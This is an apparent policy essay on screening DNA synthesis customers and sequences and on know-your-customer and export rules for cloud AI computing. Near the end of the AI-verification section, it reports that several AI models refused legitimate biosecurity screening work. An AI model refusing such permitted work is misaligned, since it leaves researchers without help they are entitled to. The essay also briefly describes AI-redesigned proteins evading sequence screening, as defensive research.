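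*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research article, responds to the base-rate problem with rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Acting on every signal wastes effort because most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting gives a real intruder time to do damage, so it suits misuse that develops slowly. It also helps only if later signals add information. If a virologist's ordinary work trips a classifier on Monday, it will probably trip it again on Tuesday, and the second flag is no stronger evidence of misuse than the first.

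Developers can also make review cheaper by having a second AI model assess each flag first and sending only the doubtful cases to a person. However, the second model also produces false positives and false negatives.

Bank reporting may have survived such low ratios because it is a mild response. The customer usually keeps the account, and the report goes into a database that investigators search when they already have a suspect. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened in 2025 had at least one bank filing on the main subject, though few of those cases began with a filing. Anthony accepts that investigators find the data useful but argues that they should need a warrant to get it. Severe measures are much rarer. The German unit blocked suspicious transactions in 106 cases in 2025, and 55 of those followed information from foreign authorities.

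A DNA company or AI developer could grade its responses in the same way, questioning most flagged customers and refusing very few. But attackers can get past mild responses more easily. Someone who lied about their purpose when opening an account can lie again when the seller asks for an explanation. A report filed for later use comes too late if the seller has already shipped the DNA.

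## DNA orders: checking the customer

A DNA supplier can act on a suspicion more easily than a bank can, because it can question the customer before it ships anything. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of events. The supplier checks who the customer is when they open an account, then checks the delivery address and payment method when they place an order. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a sequence of concern, the supplier checks the order's legitimacy by finding out who will use the DNA and what for.

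### A light check for everyone and a closer one for a few

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules from 2024: the US government's framework, British government guidance, the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC, an association of suppliers), and a standard from the international standards body ISO. All four call for an identity check on every customer and a legitimacy check on anyone who orders a sequence of concern, but they differ on the evidence a supplier should see. In this selection from the comparison, "partly" means that the rules only imply a check or include some of it.

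| Check | US (2024) | UK | IGSC | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify every customer's identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check every customer against sources such as sanctions lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| For sequences of concern, see a government-issued ID | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| For sequences of concern, look at the customer's research history | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| For sequences of concern, get a written description of the intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
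| For sequences of concern, ask who oversees biosafety at the institution | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Boldrini and Alexanian work for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that publishes free screening forms for suppliers. A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, delivery address, institution and website. The supplier checks the name against government watchlists, checks that the email address works and belongs to the institution, and finds the delivery address on a map. The customer doesn't have to show any document, so this process doesn't meet even the lowest level in NIST's identity guidelines.

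Some of these checks are unreliable. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and a match with a name on another country's list is hard to confirm or rule out if the name was originally written in a different script. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses. Requiring a university address would turn away honest scientists, but suppliers can learn very little from a personal address.

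For a sequence of concern, the forms require stronger proof of identity, such as a video call, a commercial identity service or an official document. The customer also supplies evidence of being a working scientist, such as publications, a page on the institution's website, a grant or a licence to handle a regulated pathogen. The reviewer then checks whether the evidence is recent, agrees with the rest of the form and fits the sequence. For example, work on influenza vaccines would do little to explain an order for part of a plant toxin.

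Customers must also describe what they will do with the DNA. Many write only "research purposes", so IBBIS relies more on institutions to vouch for the work. A biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of biological material at an institution, can sign the form to confirm that the institution has approved the work, so the supplier doesn't have to assess the project. But the officer can be hard to reach, and even a detailed approval doesn't list every person on a project or every sequence they might need.

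IBBIS first planned to require this signature from every established institution. It dropped this plan after learning that some highly reputable laboratories, including some that the Institut Pasteur funds, have no formal approval process. A customer without a signature can now show instead that the institution meets at least two of four conditions: it legally exists, provides biosafety oversight or training, works in the life sciences, and holds an official approval for such work. A front company could easily meet the first condition, so the value of this option depends on how closely the reviewer checks the others.

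The supplier ultimately decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information. Its reviewers often have to judge science they don't know well. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering gained "new appreciation for the other side" after trying to assess orders containing sequences from a citrus pathogen, the malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, among others.

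A supplier may also never deal with the person who will use the DNA. Local resellers collect orders from scientists in their country and pass them to a foreign manufacturer, which sees only the reseller's name. The IBBIS forms ask resellers to identify themselves and to promise to screen their own customers, but the manufacturer depends on the resellers' honesty. Carter and colleagues consider this the least developed part of customer screening.

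### From advice to a condition of federal funding

American suppliers started screening voluntarily. After researchers built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, private organisations took the first steps against misuse and had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

The US health department's 2023 guidance extended responsibility beyond the manufacturer to anyone who passes on a sequence of concern. They should verify that the recipient is legitimate and record the transfer, according to ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Customers should also tell the supplier when an order contains such a sequence and supply proof of their legitimacy. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an article on the update, presents this as a way to reduce follow-up work. Many commenters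 on the guidance had said that the greatest cost of screening was paying experts to review false positives. Some wanted the government to keep a list of approved customers, but the guidance was voluntary and left verification to suppliers and their customers.

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal money for life-science research had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics, for example, "self-attests" to its compliance on a web page titled *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. Buyers had no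 independent test results to compare with such statements.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. That July, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Congress to write the funding condition into law. ARI feared that suppliers would have less reason to invest in screening if each new administration changed the rules. The replacement arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reported an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still went unscreened. Someone with bad intentions can look for suppliers that don't screen, so screening 80% of orders protects the public less than that figure suggests.

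### The policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which appeared on 5 November 2026, replaces self-attestation with outside verification. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance.

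To get on the list, a supplier must carry out know-your-customer verification and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software or a service that NIST has verified. It must report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep its records, including its exchanges with customers, for at least eight years. According to NTI, verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so suppliers will no longer be the only ones able to report them.

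The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This matters for customer checks because the supplier deals with the buyer only once, when it sells the machine, and any of the buyer's colleagues might use it afterwards.

The penalties apply to the buyer. A university that breaks the rules may lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control where their scientists buy DNA. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

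Certifying a supplier's customer checks may be harder than certifying its software. NIST can test a screening program on a thousand sequences and count its mistakes, but there is no comparable set of customers with agreed answers. Carter and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that customer screening was not yet standardised enough to certify suppliers in it. They suggested starting with a short list of circumstances that should always prompt further questions, such as when a customer tries to stay anonymous, wants delivery to a home address or shares a name with someone on the UN sanctions list. An inspector could easily check whether a supplier followed such a list. Harder cases, like a new company with no publications, would still depend on the supplier's judgement.

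Outside experts welcomed the policy but had several concerns, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some key wording vague and thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. He also predicts much more work for biosafety officers, whose signatures IBBIS wants suppliers to rely on.

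Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but doesn't require it. She also notes that the policy applies only in the United States. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, published shortly before the policy, argues that American requirements may spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers must meet them to sell in the US market. That incentive works only on suppliers who want federally funded American customers, and a company can do good business without them.

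### Rules for everyone else

The same limit applies domestically. Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can buy DNA from any supplier, listed or not. Many suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers and may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. As NTI notes, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

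Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close this gap, but neither is law. Members introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to the bill tracker Policy Soup (*H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027. NTI therefore wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass a single law early in the next Congress. That law would cover all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever their customers are, and the Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules. A law would also be harder for a future president to undo than an executive policy.

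Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, alongside Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense, since a universal rule would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors.

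Britain relies on guidance, which is stricter about identity documents than the 2024 American framework. The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed a European Biotech Act that would require suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" to assess whether a prospective customer has a legitimate need. The proposal compares this assessment to banks' know-your-customer checks. It was still a draft in July 2026.

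### What the closer check costs, and whether AI can do it

Checking a customer's legitimacy is expensive because the work is mostly manual. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates that put the average cost per gene-length order at £0.95 for checking legitimacy and £0.10 for screening the sequence. For an order that the software has flagged, the figures rise to £73 and £0.53. If a supplier flags more orders to be safe, most of the added cost therefore comes from the extra legitimacy checks.

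Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could gather the information for these reviews. They built 41 profiles of real researchers from publications, patents and news reports, and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Most of the researchers had worked with such sequences. Seven had not, so their orders didn't fit their record, and another seven worked at institutions on a US government list of restricted parties.

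For each customer, the screener had to check whether the person worked at the stated institution, whether the institution was a genuine life-science organisation, whether the email domain belonged to it, and whether the person or institution appeared on a sanctions list. The screener also had to find earlier work related to the order. Five language models did this, first with web search alone and then also with sanctions data and databases of scientific publications. Two of the paper's authors did the same work by hand for comparison.

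| | Best AI set-up (Gemini 2.5 Pro with databases) | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Correct decision on whether to flag a concern | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The ten-point lead in the first row came mostly from the quality and relevance of the evidence the models cited. The model and the humans did equally well at deciding whether something about the customer deserves a closer look, which is the decision that matters most for security. With only 41 profiles, the study could not have reliably detected a difference of less than about 10 points.

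The AI saves money, but only on part of the process. A person still reviewed its report and decided what to do with the order, which accounted for $1.08 of the $1.18. Neither figure includes the cost of asking the customer for more documents or checking them, which suppliers would still have to pay staff to do. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a commentary on the preprint, argues that cheap, ready-made tools make it more reasonable to expect high standards of every supplier. That is plausible for small suppliers, who would otherwise have to build their own system.

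The comparison with humans probably makes the models look better than they are. The researchers repeatedly refined the instructions they gave the AI, while the human screeners received an earlier version and no special training. Another Gemini model graded the evidence, although a person graded the decisions about flags. Everyone in the set also had a findable record of work, unlike many of the students and technicians who order DNA. Acelas and colleagues expect customers with little online presence, including many researchers in poorer countries, to face longer reviews.

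The models wrongly cleared the email address in 15% of their checks on customers in China, compared with under 5% of checks elsewhere. The customers they cleared were often reputable researchers using personal addresses. The study's rules told screeners to flag such addresses, but doing so would have meant extra questions for honest scientists. A personal address is weak evidence of wrongdoing where many scientists use one, and IBBIS found the same difficulty in Africa. Some Chinese institutions appear on one country's sanctions list but not on another's, and the models could not always decide which answer was right.

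Learned detection also interfered with the experiment by mistaking customer screening for misuse. The researchers had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused to help with the screening, citing biosecurity concerns.

### Twelve orders from an honest buyer

The study by Acelas and colleagues used simulated orders, but NIST has placed real ones. It regularly buys fragments of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. In June 2025 it ordered three plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, carrying the regions that tests use to detect mpox, the smallpox virus and their relatives. The supplier noticed the smallpox sequence and made NIST complete further customer checks. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers.

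NIST reports on twelve orders. For nine of them, the supplier followed up in some way before providing the DNA. Suppliers processed the other three without any follow-up, and NIST gives three possible explanations. A supplier may not have looked for sequences of concern, which would be a failure. It may have looked and judged the sequences safe, rightly or wrongly. Or it may have found the smallpox sequence and recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, which is how a customer check should work. The result therefore doesn't establish that screening failed for a quarter of the orders, and twelve orders are too few to estimate how the whole market behaves.

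A well-known, honest buyer can learn whether suppliers notice a dangerous sequence, what they ask and how much trouble their questions cause. A government laboratory making materials for diagnostic tests had to explain itself in nine of twelve cases. This is reassuring about the suppliers' attention, but it also shows the burden on honest customers.

Such a buyer cannot learn whether a supplier would refuse a customer it ought to refuse. NIST's answers were true and easy to confirm, so a careful reviewer and one who approved everybody would both have approved the order. None of the orders came from a harmful customer, so NIST could not measure a false-negative rate. The IFP staff's order for an Ebola fragment was a somewhat harder test, since a think tank has no obvious use for one, but IFP was an honest customer too.

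Testing whether a supplier refuses orders requires an invented customer it should turn away. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research association, is developing customer profiles for this purpose. Under the new American policy, NIST will also probe suppliers as an adversary would. Acelas and colleagues tested their ten AI set-ups on one of the consortium's invented customers. All ten caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the customer's institution as genuine. One case is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it means that high scores on real researchers are poor evidence of how a screener will handle an impostor.

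## DNA orders: screening the sequence and spotting related orders

The closer customer check depends on the supplier's software flagging the sequence. If the software misses a sequence of concern, the supplier ships the order after checking little more than a name, an address and a payment card.

### Comparing an order with a list

Most screening software divides the ordered DNA into short stretches and searches a database for the known genome that most resembles each one. If the closest match comes from a pathogen or toxin that the government controls, the software flags the order. It generally clears stretches that also occur in uncontrolled organisms, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes for basic functions.

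Screening a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences is more like checking a customer's name against a sanctions list than learning what misuse looks like. A reviewer can see which entry an order matched, but the list contains only known dangers.

For years no authority kept a detailed enough list of sequences of concern. Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, found that official definitions were vague and often left the decision to the supplier. Suppliers risked losing honest customers to competitors if they were too cautious and breaking the rules if they were too lax. Industry and scientists formed the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium in 2024 to agree on what to flag, and it has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences, according to IFP. Under the American policy of November 2026, NIST will maintain the official list and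 the method for deciding what belongs on it.

### What NIST's monthly tests measure

NIST has run a monthly test of sequence screening since August 2025. Suppliers run their software on 1,000 sequences and return a label of "flag" or "no flag" for each. Only 400 sequences count towards the score, of which suppliers should flag 200. NIST includes the other 600 to conceal which ones count and to try out sequences for later tests.

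As of July 2026, NIST reported that suppliers had a median sensitivity (the share of sequences of concern they caught) of 0.9675 and a median accuracy (the share of all graded sequences they labelled correctly) of 0.9788. To pass, a supplier must score above 0.95 for sensitivity and above 0.75 for accuracy.

The pass marks come from an earlier trial, which Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*. They assembled 999 fragments, about half from genes that help controlled bacteria and viruses cause disease and half from harmless microbes, and tested six screening tools on them. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and labelled at least 97% of all fragments correctly. A majority vote among the six would have labelled every fragment correctly. When one tool's result didn't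 match NIST's label for a fragment, the other five tools' results usually did. The mismatch often arose because the tool's developers had interpreted the official definition differently.

Laird and colleagues chose pass marks that all six tools could already reach, so passing shows only that a supplier is running a competent tool properly. Nobody has worked out whether the remaining errors are few enough to be safe.

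The accuracy mark is also lenient. A supplier could catch 191 of the 200 sequences of concern, wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones, and still pass. One that matched both medians would wrongly flag about two. The difference matters much more in a real order book, where fewer than 5% of sequences are usually flagged, than in a test that is half dangerous. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 separate orders, 100 of which contain a sequence of concern:

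| Supplier's performance | Sequences of concern caught | Harmless orders flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both medians | about 97 | about 100 | 49% |
| Barely passes | about 95 | about 4,450 | 2% |

The first supplier would spend about £14,000 on checking the legitimacy of flagged orders, and the second more than £330,000, at the British estimate of £73 per order. Laird and colleagues put sensitivity first because a missed sequence never leads to a customer check, but like Axelsson they worry that false alarms wear reviewers down. Even a correct flag means only that the sequence is dangerous, and most people who order such sequences are probably honest scientists.

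Suppliers know when they are taking a well-known test, so a good score doesn't prove that they use the same settings on paying customers. The median also leaves out suppliers that don't take part. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The graded sequences come from organisms that experts have already classified, so the test is a weak measure of how well suppliers catch dangers missing from the lists.

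Placing real orders also tests the staff's decisions. In one published test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus's genome. Experts have argued fiercely about the methods used in such tests. IFP reports that several unpublished studies, conducted with industry and government, also found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer. IFP's co-authors worked on one of them, and outsiders cannot check any of them.

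IFP also modelled how much protection screening gives when only some suppliers do it. In the model, a buyer may give up, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or slip past one that does, and may try again after a refusal. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely helps, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50–60%. The exact figures depend on assumed probabilities. The result also holds only if buyers can't easily tell which suppliers screen, so IFP opposed publishing lists of those that do. Such a list will be published under the American policy so that universities know where they may buy.

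### Proteins that no list contains

List-based screening assumes that a dangerous protein will resemble a known one. AI design tools weaken this assumption because they can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that may do the same job as natural ones.

In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, first released in December 2024, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and checked whether existing screening tools would detect the redesigned versions. Some tools did not detect them reliably. After the developers patched their software, the tools caught on average 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

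The 97% figure measures detection of one kind of redesign after the developers had studied it, so it doesn't predict how well the tools would detect other kinds. It also depends on computer predictions about which proteins would work, and those predictions can be wrong. NIST, Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience redesigned safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and measured them in the laboratory. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals, but did not necessarily keep their function. So some of the designs that worry screeners would probably be useless to an attacker.

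That was reassuring about the tools of the time. IFP concluded in June 2026 that AI-enabled evasion was not the most pressing problem, since a bad actor could find a supplier that doesn't screen, but it was not confident that this would remain true. Five months later, three staff members of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, were more worried. They wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further.

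Even with patches, screening covers only dangers that somebody has already found. Learned prediction of function is meant to catch others, using software that estimates what a protein would do, however little it resembles anything on a list. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Beyond sequence similarity*. They include researchers from NIST, Microsoft and several organisations that develop screening tools, so some have a commercial interest in the idea.

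Their argument starts with the number of possible proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so even a chain of 75 has about 4 × 10⁹⁷ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Very few of these would be useful, because the chain has to fold properly and fit its target. Fewer than one in 100 billion may be able to perform even a simple binding task. Working proteins are all subject to the same physical constraints, so they share patterns that a model can learn.

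Abel and colleagues propose beginning with small models that each test for one narrow function, such as the ability to act as a particular type of toxin, rather than with a program that explains what every protein does. Developers would train each model on proteins that have the function and on others that lack it. The model would classify the function as ruled out, likely or undetermined, and a reviewer would examine proteins in the last two groups. The work would start with toxins because scientists understand them comparatively well. Some tools already include elements of function prediction.

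This would make sequence screening more like a content classifier, with the same problem with false alarms. If a supplier ran 50 of these models and each wrongly flagged one harmless order in 1,000, independently of the others, together they would flag nearly 5% of harmless orders. Abel and colleagues expect a large collection of separate models to scale poorly and hope that broader ones will replace them. They also note that experts have not agreed which functions to flag, that most laboratory data describe natural proteins or their close relatives, and that developers don't know enough about where the predictions fail. The training data could help an attacker, so they want secure institutions to hold it and let suppliers use the finished models without seeing the examples.

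Hopkins warns that list-based policies may quickly become obsolete as AI design improves. Learned prediction could help, but Abel and colleagues present it as a complement to lists. A list remains the simplest way to stop someone from ordering a known pathogen, since such an order requires no AI design.

### Orders that another supplier receives

Screening software checks only the orders one supplier receives. A customer refused by one supplier can try another, which usually has no way of learning about the refusal. A customer can also split purchases among suppliers so that none sees enough to become suspicious. Seltzer and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, attribute this gap to guidance that focuses on individual suppliers and orders.

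Suppliers have good reasons for not sharing order information with each other. An order can reveal a drug company's unpublished research, and the supplier may have promised to keep it confidential. Suppliers compete for the same customers, so sharing information about them could break competition law, and a company that wrongly reports a customer might be sued. According to Seltzer and colleagues, industry associations have helped suppliers agree on standards but often have no system for exchanging order information. International sharing is even harder, and Hopkins notes that mistrust between the United States and China inhibits exchanges about suspicious customers.

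A supplier can at least examine all the pieces in one order together. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders*, argue that short fragments provide too little information when judged one at a time. They propose checking how much of a gene or genome the fragments in an order, or in related orders, cover together. Their paper demonstrates the approach but does not report on a system in routine use.

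Several public proposals would let someone see orders across suppliers. The least ambitious is to keep better records. The open letter of June 2026 that FAI helped organise asks suppliers to record orders and sequences, including those that would raise no concern on their own, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. The American policy already requires listed suppliers to keep records for eight years. Records may deter a buyer who fears being caught, but they don't stop a shipment unless somebody compares them in time.

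Seltzer and colleagues propose a network that would make the comparison. Suppliers would send it information about sequences and customers under rules that protect them from liability for sharing, as airlines already do with safety data. Analysts could look for related orders, or for a customer who keeps trying new suppliers after a refusal, and then alert the industry. They could also measure how often these things happen, which nobody knows. Seltzer and colleagues want the network to collect as little data as possible and accept that it would work only if most suppliers joined.

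SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit that offers free encrypted screening, suggests using the screening service to spot related orders. Because the service would check orders for many suppliers, it could detect when pieces of one dangerous sequence were going to different places and alert the suppliers or the police, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Suppliers could then pause the remaining orders until the customer proved that the work was authorised. This avoids asking governments to exchange their records, but it too depends on very wide adoption.

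The Senate bill, S. 3741, would require suppliers to adopt privacy-preserving ways to detect split orders, according to a summary by ARI (2026). The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a mechanism for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers. Neither has yet produced a working system. In June 2026, IFP said that efforts to build an industry-wide clearinghouse were at an early stage, with much work remaining. Detection across suppliers is still mostly a proposal, and it has no published error rates.

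No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so developers of a machine-learning detector would have no real attacks to train it on. Adding up matches against a list avoids that problem, but honest laboratories would still trigger alarms because they buy from several suppliers and one person often orders for a whole group. A network that linked each account to its laboratory could dismiss many of these alarms, but only if the suppliers' customer checks were accurate.

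## Cloud computing: identifying the renter and monitoring the workload

Unlike a DNA supplier, which loses control of an order once it ships, a cloud provider keeps control throughout the rental. It can check the customer at the start, monitor how they use the chips and cut them off later. But it learns less about the customer's purpose, because a cloud order specifies only the number of chips and hours, while a DNA order includes the sequence.

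### What the provider can see

When an engineer rents several hundred AI chips for her company, the cloud provider will have a contract, a billing address, bank details and the network addresses from which her team signs in. It will also know which chips they use, in which data centre and for how long, and how much data they move in and out. The provider needs most of this information to run its machines and send a bill.

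A cloud provider usually doesn't know what its chips are computing. Providers commonly promise not to look at customers' files without a specific reason, such as a court order or a request for technical help, and many customers encrypt their data. Customers can also pay for confidential computing, which keeps the provider from seeing data while it is being processed.

Small customers can typically sign up online with a payment card, with low limits on what they can rent. Renting several hundred AI chips usually requires a negotiated contract, and the provider will want to know that the customer can pay. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to check their largest customers most carefully, and these are also the customers that can train powerful models. But a credit check only shows that a customer will probably pay, so a well-funded front company could pass it.

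As with DNA, the customer may be a reseller that rents computing power in bulk and sells it on. The provider can then measure every hour of use without knowing who the users are.

### The case for a duty to check

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that the US government should make providers verify any customer whose computing use passes a high threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. They considered this more flexible than export controls on chips, because a provider can still limit or suspend a rental after it has begun. The reports could warn the government of a sudden advance by a developer it had never heard of, and would also cover foreign companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

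One objection to the scheme is its cost, since banks spend tens of billions of dollars a year on similar duties. Egan and Heim respond that it would apply only above a computing threshold, and that so few developers train models at the frontier that most customers would never notice it. They want the government to adjust the threshold as the technology changes, which would require regular reassessment of how much computing is dangerous.

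Another objection is that customers may leave American providers that ask awkward questions for foreign ones that don't, and the US government can then no longer see their work. Honest companies might also leave if they don't want a foreign government to hold a record of their research. Egan and Heim therefore ask the United States to persuade other countries to adopt matching schemes. Otherwise, a strict American rule could move some of the riskiest customers to less careful providers.

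### The proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the branch of cloud computing that rents out servers, storage and networks. According to *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, US providers would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program" with detailed procedures for identifying foreign customers and reporting on them to the department. The proposal would also have placed duties on providers' foreign resellers.

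Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that this duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by choosing not to look. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, one of two orders behind the proposal, provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations on a very large cluster of linked machines.

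The identification duty went much further than Egan and Heim's plan because it applied to rentals of any size. Providers would have had to identify even a foreign student renting one small server. The duty would also have affected Americans, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists further burdens. The rule would have covered companies that speed up websites or look up internet addresses, neither of which involves training AI. Providers would have needed internal and outside audits, and advance government approval of their identification programmes. Violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

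*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024) is one of the responses, from a trade group for hosting companies, data centres and similar businesses. Most of its members are small or medium-sized. An identification programme costs about the same to design for a thousand customers as for a million, so a duty without a size threshold most burdens companies like these, few of which could host a frontier training run.

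The proposal has not become law. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although the other order, from the last days of Trump's first term, had also called for customer identification. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists the scheme as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. American providers must still obey sanctions law, and many check customers for their own reasons, but they have no general duty to identify foreign renters.

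### Export rules that follow the chip

The government turned instead to export controls, which had long not covered rented computing. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built a business on such rentals.

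Attempts at wider control failed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the US withdrew a later draft rule that would have required its approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

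Narrower duties remained. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. The recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. In June the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate owners.

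The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it was meant to prevent companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

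"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Running nonstop at their theoretical maximum speed, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ calculations. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the training reports proposed in 2024 would have, but only to those headquartered in certain places.

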